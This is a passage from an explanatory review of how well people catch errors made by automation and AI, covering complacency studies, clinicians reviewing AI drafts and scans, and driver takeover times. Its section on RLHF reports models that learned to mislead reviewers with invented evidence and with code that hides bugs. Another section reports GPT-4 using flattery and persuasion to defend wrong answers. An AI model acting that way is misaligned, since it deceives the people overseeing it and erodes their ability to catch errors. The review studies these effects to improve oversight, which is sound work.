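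Several causes could explain why people miss that late failure: it is rare, it comes after a long watch, and it follows a longer faultless run than an early failure does. To separate these causes, an experimenter could show some people a failure beforehand and then give everyone the same long watch. Both groups would be equally tired, so if the people who had seen a failure did much better, their advantage would come from knowing that the machine can fail and what a failure looks like.

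### The reliability paradox

All of these causes, apart from the passage of time, grow stronger as machines improve. A better machine gives people more reason to attend to something else, fails less often, and runs longer before its first failure. As a result, people catch a smaller share of a machine's failures the more reliable it is. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems*, found that people were worse at detecting failures in a system that was 98% reliable than in one that was 87% reliable.

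This does not mean that better machines produce worse results overall. Suppose 1,000 faults occur, a machine deals with most of them, and a person has the chance to catch the rest. The person's detection rates below are invented, but they fall as the machine becomes more reliable, as the paradox predicts.

| | Machine handles 80% | Machine handles 90% | Machine handles 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults left for the person | 200 | 100 | 20 |
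| Share the person catches | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Faults nobody catches | 40 | 50 | 14 |
| Faults nobody catches if the machine stops working | 200 | 500 | 700 |

Improving the machine from 80% to 90% increases the number of faults that go uncaught. The machine leaves half as many faults, but the person's miss rate rises by a factor of two and a half, from 20% to 50%. Improving the machine to 98% would reduce uncaught faults even if the person caught none. In general, uncaught faults increase only if the person's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the machine's failure rate shrinks.

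The last row assumes that the machine stops working without warning and that the person keeps checking at the old rate. Under those assumptions, the person supervising the best machine is the least prepared. The flight-simulation researchers tested something similar when they switched their routine off. The person and the routine together had already done better when the routine's reliability varied, and the gap was particularly large after the shutdown. People start to check more once failures multiply, so the figure of 700 is pessimistic, but the simulation suggests they do not adjust completely within 20 minutes.

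If people become inattentive when an agent works perfectly, a slightly worse agent might make a better teammate. Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, tested this idea with 104 people, each of whom worked with two AI agents to capture a moving target in a simulation. Unlike the supervisors in the flight simulation, these people took part in the chase themselves. Rodriguez varied how reliable the agents were and measured how people perceived them and how the task turned out. Less reliable agents sometimes brought unintended benefits, depending on the task and its environment.

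Rodriguez also used mediation modelling, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. Trust, situation awareness and individual differences all helped explain the link between the agents' reliability and performance. This is consistent with the idea that a visibly imperfect agent keeps people alert, but mediation models cannot by themselves establish what caused what, because the experimenter controls reliability but only measures trust. Performance also depends on how well the agents chase the target, so it does not directly measure how many errors people noticed. In a separate experiment with 119 people making decisions with robots, Rodriguez found that lower reliability could help people calibrate their trust, because it let them recognise several kinds of erroneous cue.

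Making an agent worse on purpose would still usually do more harm than good. In the table, going back from 98% to 80% would raise the person's detection rate from 30% to 80% but let 26 more faults through. It could make sense if total breakdown were the main danger, or if the extra errors were harmless and served as practice.

### Does a missed failure show complacency?

The researchers called what happened in the flight simulation "complacency". Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this in *Attention and Complacency* (2000): "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). They think the fault may lie with the design of the system. They argue that a person with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and should look least often at whatever is least likely to need it. Even an ideal observer would therefore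 check a reliable machine rarely and miss some of its failures. To show that people are complacent, a researcher has to show that they checked less often than they should have.

In the flight simulation, for example, a fault that the routine missed stayed on the gauge for ten seconds. Someone who looked at the gauges once every 30 seconds, and recognised every fault they saw, would catch only a third of the routine's failures. To catch all of them, they would have to look every ten seconds, or 60 times in a block.

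The more reliable routine had two such failures in each block, so a fault was visible for 20 of the 600 seconds, and a glance at a random moment had a 1 in 30 chance of finding one. The less reliable routine had seven failures, which raised the chance to about 1 in 9. If missing a failure does as much harm as looking away from the joystick and the fuel 20 times, the ideal observer checks the less reliable gauges every ten seconds and never checks the more reliable ones. This observer misses every failure of the more reliable routine without being complacent. If a missed failure does as much harm as looking away 100 times, the ideal observer checks every ten seconds in both cases. But with only one ten-second failure every two hours, the chance per glance falls to 1 in 720, and even this observer should stop looking.

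The participants' low detection rate cannot show that they checked too little, because they had no stated costs to weigh and were told to concentrate on the other tasks. The comparison with the other group cannot show this either, because people who have seen the reliability drop every 20 minutes have good reason to keep checking in case it drops again.

The dispute is partly about definitions. The manual for NASA's collection of aviation incident reports, which Parasuraman and colleagues quote, defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. Under that definition, a person whose assumption was justified but wrong is not complacent. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who ran a later flight-simulation experiment with 120 non-pilots, define complacency as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. Under their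 definition, every missed failure counts as complacency, even when the ideal observer would have missed it too.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts the test that Moray and Inagaki asked for. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and calculates the best one. According to the model, the best strategy should be the same whatever the reliability of the automation. This can be consistent with Moray and Inagaki's argument because, as explained above, if missing a failure is serious enough, frequent checking is worthwhile at every reliability in the range tested.

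The researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have. This is evidence against the view that they were behaving like ideal observers. But their monitoring became more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. The researchers conclude that complacency does not explain the poor performance. People may instead have begun with a bad strategy and slowly learned a better one.

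The flight-simulation results give defenders of the original interpretation two good replies. First, an ideal observer looks away from the gauges to gain something elsewhere, but the people who missed more failures did no better at the joystick or fuel tasks. Second, an ideal observer should have noticed quickly when the routine stopped working altogether, but the constant-reliability group was slow to adjust. Moray and Inagaki could answer that the groups may have been too small to reveal small gains, and that someone with good reason to look rarely will also be slow to discover that the reason no longer holds.

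The review that found complacency in experts takes a position between the two sides by treating complacency mainly as a matter of how people allocate attention. On this view, calling people complacent need not mean they are lazy, though outside the laboratory it often does. Aerossurance reports that when the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch analysed accidents and near misses involving track workers, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, applying to 75% of them. Such a broad label gives little guidance on how to prevent further incidents.

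An experiment could separate complacency from sensible neglect by telling people the penalty for missing a failure and what they could earn on their other tasks, giving them enough experience to learn how reliable the machine was, and recording every look with an eye-tracker. People would be complacent if they looked less often than the calculated best and earned less as a result, but not if they looked as often as the best strategy required, however many failures they missed. The eye-tracker would also identify people who looked at a fault without recognising it, who need a clearer display more than a warning about complacency. The experimenter could raise the penalty for a miss halfway through, because an observer dividing attention sensibly should respond by looking more.

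An employer may help by telling people to check the machine more often if they check it less than they should. But if they already divide their time well, extra checking will harm their other work more than it helps, and the remedy is to make the machine's failures easier to notice.

### Errors that people see happen

Some failures take very little monitoring to notice. When a robot arm drops a box, people see and hear the error and react before anyone asks them to. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022) measured how quickly people react. The study had 23 people teach a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta from a crate. The arm worked faultlessly in a practice task and with the first box, but it dropped the second. Its movements were scripted, so the participants' teaching did not affect them.

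All 23 people said afterwards that they had seen the robot make an error, and 21 reacted visibly, on average 0.5 seconds after it. The other two showed no visible change in their faces, so visible reactions are an imperfect measure of detection. People were watching the arm closely and had nothing else to do, so they noticed the error even though it was the robot's first and should have been easy to miss.

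For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot arm in the hallway of a university building for about three weeks, six hours a day, with no experimenter present. The researchers programmed some errors, such as leaving out the coffee capsule or failing to press the button, and the robot also made unplanned ones. Forty-nine people took part, and the robot made 43 errors in front of them.

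| | Laboratory, 2022 | Hallway, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 49 |
| Errors | One dropped box per person | 43 errors of nine kinds |
| Errors that drew a visible reaction | 21 of 23 | 42 of 43 |
| Average reaction time | 0.5 seconds | 18.8 seconds |
| Clock starts when | The coder is certain of the error | A participant could first have recognised the error |

The laboratory and hallway reaction times are not comparable because timing started at different points. In the laboratory, it started only when the person coding the video was completely certain that the error was happening, so a participant could react before timing began. In the hallway, it started at the earliest moment when anyone could have recognised the error, which makes the times longer. The hallway times also had an average of 18.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds, which suggests that many reactions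 were fairly quick and a few were very slow, so the average may not describe a typical case.

People can be expected to react slowly to errors that are less obvious than a dropped box. A robot that leaves out the capsule still completes the rest of the procedure and delivers a cup of hot water. One customer seems to have commented on the mistake only on receiving the cup. The robot did not signal its error, but a person who wanted coffee could hardly overlook the result.

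People often had another chance to respond when an error had later consequences. Of the 22 hallway errors that were not corrected immediately, 14 drew more reactions as the robot went on. These later reactions tended to be more explicit, with people working out aloud what had gone wrong. In 44% of all errors, someone physically tried to help the robot, which is a step towards recovery, although some of the help was mistaken and caused new errors.

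People reacted to nearly every error, but some of the same reactions also occurred when nothing was wrong. People smiled in response to 60% of errors, but they also smiled at moments without an error in 62% of interactions. Grimaces and attempts to help were better signs of an error because they appeared only after one. Some customers also mistook correct behaviour for an error, for example when the robot deliberately picked up two cups so that the coffee would not be too hot to hold. In the laboratory, Stiber and colleagues trained a program to detect the dropped box from people's faces. It detected every drop in the recordings it was meant to handle, but raised about 0.6 false alarms per trial. Detection would be harder in a hallway full of people laughing with their friends.

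The experiments do not quite show that people are good at noticing physical errors and bad at noticing errors on a screen. The people in front of the robots had little else to do, and people who watched only the gauges in the flight simulation also caught the failures very efficiently. People might notice subtle physical errors no more often than they notice a shifted pointer. In another experiment, the flight-simulation researchers had software take over one task at a time and make small mistakes, such as letting the target drift slowly. Participants reported the mistakes only afterwards, and they mentioned half of those in the joystick task, 40% of those in the gauge task and a quarter of those in the fuel task. A fair comparison would give people a second job and then have a robot either drop the box or put it down slightly in the wrong place.

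The hallway study hints at how people might behave once the robot had become routine. Seven people came back for more coffee, and most of them stopped filming the robot. Three began to walk away, look at their phones or read the consent forms while it worked.

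## Finding errors in work the AI hands over

Errors in written work are harder to see than errors in a robot's physical tasks. A customer who orders coffee and gets hot water knows that the robot has failed, even if they weren't watching. But if a patient asks about a swollen leg, an AI-drafted reply that overlooks a possible blood clot can be as polite and well organised as one that sends the patient to hospital. The reader has no movements to watch for signs of trouble, and language models rarely make the spelling mistakes and clumsy sentences that reveal a careless human writer.

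Reviewers have one advantage over people who monitor a running machine, which is that a draft stays on the screen until they have finished with it, whereas the gauges in the flight simulation reset after ten seconds. Reviewers can reread a doubtful passage or look something up, so what they catch depends heavily on how much time they are willing to spend.

### The cost of checking

Suppose a doctor takes four minutes to answer a patient's message herself. With an AI draft, she spends one minute reading it, two comparing it with the patient's record, and another two correcting it if it is faulty. If half the drafts need correcting, a thorough review also takes four minutes on average, so the AI saves her no time. Skipping the record cuts the average to two minutes or less, but she can then miss drafts that contradict it.

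The figures above are invented, but real drafts can also take more time than they save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that examined 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors and evaluated drafts from six language models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Editing a draft can take a doctor longer than writing the reply from scratch, according to C4TBH's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*. The drafts frequently introduced errors and unnecessary details, and often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions. Missing questions are particularly difficult for a reviewer because they leave nothing on the page to correct.

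### Drafted messages to patients

To test how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 practising primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a draft to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

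PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one doctor dealt with all four. For each error, between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix it, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Two of the errors were false statements and two were omissions, so neither kind was much easier to catch. Danger to the patient didn't make an error easier to notice either, as only five doctors flagged the ketoacidosis.

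Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft without correcting the error. A hospital that checks its logs for edits to AI drafts would count those doctors as careful reviewers.

The researchers suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This is plausible, but 4 of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, while the targets that people miss in visual searches appear in only one search in a hundred. If dangerous omissions are much rarer in a real inbox, doctors may catch an even smaller share of them. After the test, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

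All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so we can't tell from the results how many would have made the same errors on their own. A tired doctor might mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without a draft. The typo and the outdated vaccination advice are easier to attribute to the draft, since a doctor writing from scratch would have had to introduce them herself.

### Wrong ratings on a scan

Radiologists who use AI usually review its proposal with the original evidence in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a rating presented as an AI system's suggestion. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

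| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study used no real AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the study measured how radiologists respond to advice presented as a machine's, and that its figures don't carry over directly to a deployed product. The table also compares good advice with bad advice, and good advice presumably raised some of the scores in the middle column. To measure how much harm a wrong suggestion does, we would need to know how the same radiologists would have rated the same scans without advice.

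A newer pilot study by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham makes that comparison with a commercial AI product, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports. Ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with software that marked suspicious regions. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader catches) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

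Eye-tracking showed that the readers also searched these images a little less thoroughly. They made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These reductions of about 6% and 4% seem too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. The readers probably looked at many of the same places as before but judged them differently.

Their results on normal scans support this. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers correctly passed 39% as normal with the AI, up from 21% without it. The marks came with scores, and low scores may have reassured the readers. In one normal case, the AI's three marks scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who wrongly marked a region fell from six to two.

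On the scans that the AI got wrong, readers flagged fewer cancers and fewer normal scans with the AI's help than without it. If the medians are treated as hit and false-alarm rates, c rises from −0.68 to 0, while d′ falls from −0.25 to −0.56. (Both d′ values are negative because these normal scans were hard enough that the AI misread them, and unaided readers flagged them more often than the cancers.) Most of the change is therefore a greater reluctance to flag anything. This calculation is rough because the medians come from ten people, and the AI-assisted reading always came second, so some of the reluctance may have had nothing to do with the AI.

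### Predictions and diagnoses

Nurses have a similar task when software predicts which patients are about to deteriorate. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. Participants saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, AI notes on the relevant data, both, or neither, and rated how concerned they were about the patient. They performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. The percentages compare how well the ratings matched the patients' condition, not how many emergencies were missed.

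Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an algorithm whose predictions were poor in some cases that participants handled easily without AI. Participants who saw these predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse, even though every version of the display included the patient's vital signs and lab results, which should have helped them overrule the algorithm. Morey and colleagues think the prediction changed how people thought about the patient in the first place. They don't attribute the errors to laziness or to a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI.

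Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by errors in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included such training. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Three assessors, who did not know which doctors had received the faulty advice, scored the doctors' reasoning. The doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with faulty advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

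This average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, since the faulty-advice group also received three correct ones. If the whole adjusted difference came from the three faulty cases, these doctors scored about 28 points lower on each. Some of them presumably never saw an error, because only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. But the comparison group received three more correct recommendations, so part of the gap may reflect the help those gave rather than harm from the errors. The two effects can't be separated because the trial had no third group working without AI.

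A similar trial in 2026 used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and gave all 72 doctors faulty recommendations for three of the six cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers derived these ratings from three language models of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the gain came from the faulty cases, the doctors who saw only the recommendations had missed errors they were capable of catching.

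Neither trial shows whether errors have become harder to find as models have improved, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but those that remained could be subtler than those an experimenter would invent.

### Answers trained to win approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters approve a wrong answer because it sounds convincing, the training rewards whatever made it convincing.

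*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder for people to find. In the question-answering task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared models before and after RLHF, without telling the reviewers which model produced the work.

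The researchers used two versions of the training for the questions. One rewarded answers that resembled those people had approved in the same kind of task, and the other drew on users' general preferences between chatbots. The researchers did not have enough human ratings of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated how reviewers worked in a pilot study, and it agreed with the reviewers' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) nearly as well as the reviewers agreed with one another (0.63).

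| Task and training | Wrong work that reviewers approved, before and after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues call approving wrong work a false positive, but for someone looking for failures it is a miss. The training barely increased the share of the AI's answers and programs that were correct, yet reviewers approved more of them. With task-specific training, the reviewers' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Reviewers put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on questions in both cases and spending slightly longer on programs after the training (558 seconds instead of 540).

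The reviewers' comments suggest why they accepted the wrong answers. Before the training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, sometimes defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After it, the arguments were more consistent and their fallacies subtler. The model made up evidence both before and after the training, but the evidence it made up afterwards was more persuasive. For a question about open-access journals, the trained model made up economic statistics, which a reviewer cited as a reason to agree.

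In its programs, the trained model made fewer of the familiar slips that reviewers tended to look for first, such as code that reads past the end of a list. It also wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so reviewers gave up following the logic and relied on running tests. Incorrect programs then passed all of the three to five tests that a reviewer wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the earlier model's program failed the reviewer's tests.

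When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the resulting models misled reviewers far less often. This is good evidence that the reward, rather than further training itself, caused the problem.

The experiment gave reviewers three minutes with passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which most people would need well over ten minutes to read. Reviewers therefore had to rely on the model's argument, and more time would probably have exposed some of the invented evidence. The models were also small, with seven billion parameters each. A much stronger model that learned from better-informed raters would give fewer wrong answers, but the raters would still reward the errors they failed to notice.

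### When the AI defends its error

Asking the AI about a suspected error is quick and feels like checking, but the response may make the error harder to reject. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, in which Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

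When a consultant questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and other information to support it. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4 apologised, flattered the consultant and again assured them of its effort, but it kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of tactics, including showing calculations, appealing to partnership ("we"), and suggesting that the user had not supplied the necessary data.

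The apologies can easily mislead a reviewer. A reply that begins "You are correct in your assessment" reads like a correction, so someone in a hurry may assume that the recommendation has changed too. To find out, they have to compare the new recommendation with the old one.

Walsh puts the study's size at 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts it at 244. The smaller number may cover only those who challenged the model, since Walsh describes the 72 as people who tried to validate its output. The task resembles one in a larger experiment with 758 consultants, for which BCG chose a business problem that had a right answer and on which GPT-4 was likely to mislead anyone who relied on it completely. If it was the same task, many of the objections were probably justified, though a firm defence of a recommendation does help the reviewer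 when the recommendation is right.

The logs are good evidence of what GPT-4 wrote when challenged, but weaker evidence of how it affected the consultants. Someone who stopped objecting may have been persuaded, grown tired, or decided to ignore the advice. The people who objected longest may also have raised different objections from those who stopped early, so it is hard to tell how much of the escalation came from continued objections.

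GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models may respond differently to criticism. But a model that gave way to every objection would not help much, because it would abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones. A reviewer needs a reply that depends on whether the objection is sound. Without that, arguing with the AI is a poor test of its answer, and the consultant study recommends checking facts outside the chat.

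### Experts and novices

Experience helps most clearly when an AI reports something that isn't there. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the supposed AI suggested a wrong rating, but they did much better than beginners. When the suggested rating was too suspicious, the beginners moved significantly further towards it than either of the more experienced groups.

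*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern in brain scans. Nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without AI, which marked some harmless features as aneurysms (dangerous bulges in an artery). On the scans with these false alarms, inexperienced readers reported nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group's 30 readings came from just three people, so one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could have made a large difference.

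AI can also change a trainee's confidence without changing their answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they revised their assessments after seeing the AI's output. They changed ratings about as often because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI. A resident who does this may become surer of a wrong rating without looking at the scan again.

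It is much less certain that experience helps people catch omissions. The family doctors who missed the blood clot and the ketoacidosis were all practising physicians, and Biro and colleagues did not compare them with students. Expertise might help less here because the expert has to think of the missing diagnosis without a prompt, while reading a draft reply that already offers a reasonable explanation. An expert who sees a mark on a harmless blood vessel, by contrast, can look at that spot and recognise the vessel.

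Faulty reasoning has been studied less than false facts or omissions. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewers often recognised obvious fallacies and missed subtle ones, but the researchers did not compare more and less capable reviewers, which they list as a limitation. None of these experiments gave experts and novices the same mixture of false facts, omissions and faulty reasoning, so they can't show which group is more likely to miss which kind of error.

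Morey and colleagues write that neither years of practice nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. The radiology results suggest that this claim is too strong for false findings, at least in a specialist's own field. For omissions, it may be safer for reviewers to reach a judgement before seeing the AI's. When readers in the Nottingham study read the scans without the AI, they caught 71% of the cancers it had missed. But reading every scan unaided first takes as long as doing the work without AI, so a hospital would have to reserve this approach for cases where a missed diagnosis does serious harm.

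## Understanding how far a failure reaches, and the time this takes

A doctor who spots a wrong dose in an AI-drafted message can correct it within seconds, which is enough if the error was a one-off. But if the system took the dose from an outdated list, she also has to find out which other messages relied on the list, how long it has been out of date, and whether the system is still using it. Other work that uses the list, such as refill reminders, may be wrong too.

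She can answer some of this quickly with a well-chosen check. Suppose she thinks a one-off slip and an outdated list are equally likely. The next draft about the same medicine has a 1% chance of being wrong if the error was a slip, but is certain to be wrong if the list is outdated. A correct draft would therefore rule out the list, while a wrong one would raise the probability that the list is outdated from 50% to about 99%. She would learn almost nothing from a draft picked at random, because it probably wouldn't mention the medicine.

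To work out when the failure began, she can look for the last message she knows was right and the first she knows was wrong. Her approval of a message is poor evidence that it was right, since the doctors in the drafting experiment let most of the errors through. If her estimate of the failure's scope is too narrow, some patients keep the wrong dose, and if it is too wide, she spends the afternoon rechecking correct messages.

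Extra time doesn't help people who have settled on a wrong explanation and spend the time confirming it. Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, suggests that the bridge crew of the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad did this before the ship collided with a tanker in 2018. On this account, the crew had a fixed, incorrect picture of the situation, looked for information that fitted it and failed to take in information that didn't. The accident is much debated, and Josten presents this explanation as an assumption.

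### The time budget

People recover from a failure in time only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < time until the harm can no longer be prevented

with both sides measured from the start of the failure. Two invented cases show how the budget works, one with minutes available and one with seconds.

In the first, an agent assigns parcels to delivery vans. At 10:00 it starts using a faulty postcode table and puts three parcels a minute on the wrong van. The vans leave at 10:40. A warehouse worker notices a misplaced parcel at 10:12. She needs 15 minutes to work out which postcodes are affected and since when, 3 minutes to decide what to do, and 1 minute for every ten parcels she moves. The table below compares three ways she could respond.

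| | Investigates at once | Pauses the agent, then investigates | Moves the one parcel, investigates after finding another at 10:22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stops misplacing parcels | 10:30 | 10:13 | 10:40 |
| Worker understands the scope | 10:27 | 10:28 | 10:37 |
| Worker decides what to do | 10:30 | 10:31 | 10:40 |
| Parcels on the wrong van | 90 | 39 | 120 |
| Worker finishes moving them | 10:39 | 10:35 | 10:52, after the vans have left |

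Moving the one parcel feels quick, but it leaves the cause of the failure in place. By treating the failure as finished, she loses ten minutes, which is long enough for all the other misplaced parcels to go to the wrong town. Pausing the agent takes a minute but saves her four, because fewer parcels go astray while she thinks. It also delays every correctly sorted parcel by 18 minutes, so it would be a bad choice if most of the day's parcels still had to go through the agent before 10:40.

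In the second case, a car is steering and braking itself at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Its sensors have missed a stationary lorry, which comes into the driver's view 180 metres ahead. The car needs 60 metres to stop under full braking, so the driver has to start braking within 120 metres, or 4 seconds. She takes 1 second to look up, 1.5 to recognise that the car isn't going to brake, 0.5 to choose braking over steering, and 0.5 to move her foot to the pedal. This adds up to 3.5 seconds and leaves 15 metres to spare. If she waits one more second to see whether the car will react, she starts braking 45 metres from the lorry and hits it at about 54 km/h.

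A time budget that is long enough for the average driver is too short for many others. If total times are normally distributed with a mean of 3.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second, 31% of drivers will start braking too late.

The driver should brake before working out why the car failed to detect the lorry, and the warehouse worker can likewise pause the agent before she looks for the cause. Both actions limit the harm whatever the cause turns out to be. But she should investigate before she moves any parcels, because moving one is enough only if no others are wrong, and she hasn't checked the others.

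### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have timed people's responses to a machine's limits most thoroughly in driving. They usually measure takeover time, the time from a warning or critical event on the road until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

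Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, and in 486 of the 520 conditions the car issued a takeover request. These times therefore give little idea of how long drivers need to notice a silent failure. They also run only until the driver's first action, whether or not the driver has understood what is happening.

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured part of that understanding. They showed 34 people animated videos, each 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars, seen from the driver's position. After each video, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each one as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed. The table lists the results alongside takeover times and an earlier simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues summarise.

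| What the driver does | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Looks away from another task | 0.5 seconds on average | Gold and colleagues |
| Puts hands on the wheel | 1.5 seconds on average | Gold and colleagues |
| First brakes, steers or presses a button | 2.72 seconds on average | Zhang and colleagues |
| Checks the mirrors | About 3 seconds on average | Gold and colleagues |
| Knows how many cars are nearby | No clear improvement after 7 seconds | Lu and colleagues |
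| Knows where the cars are | No clear improvement after 12 seconds | Lu and colleagues |
| Knows which cars are faster or slower | Still improving at 20 seconds | Lu and colleagues |

The average driver acts several seconds before she could describe the traffic well. This may not matter if she only has to brake for an obstacle ahead, but it matters much more if she has to change lanes, because she needs to know whether a car is coming up quickly beside her. Speeds take longest to judge because people first have to find the cars and then watch how they move. Eye-tracking data fit this explanation, since participants switched their gaze to the mirrors less often as a video went on.

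The motorway study probably underestimates how long a real driver needs. Its participants looked at an empty screen before each video and had nothing else to do during it, whereas a driver may have been reading and has to steer while working out what is going on. The participants were also young, between 20 and 31 years old. However, a driver can ignore many of the cars that they had to remember. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) put the time that visually distracted drivers need to regain situation awareness at about 7 seconds.

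Drivers may also be poor judges of whether they have understood enough. In the motorway study, participants who said they had enough time did not place the cars significantly more accurately than those who said they hadn't. This comparison involved about 30 people, so it could have missed a modest relationship, but it offers little support for letting drivers decide when they are ready.

Takeover times also depend on how much time drivers believe they have. In experiments, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average with a long time budget than with a short one. They could use this time to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position, so a slow takeover can be a careful one. Several studies found that when time was short, drivers responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering severely.

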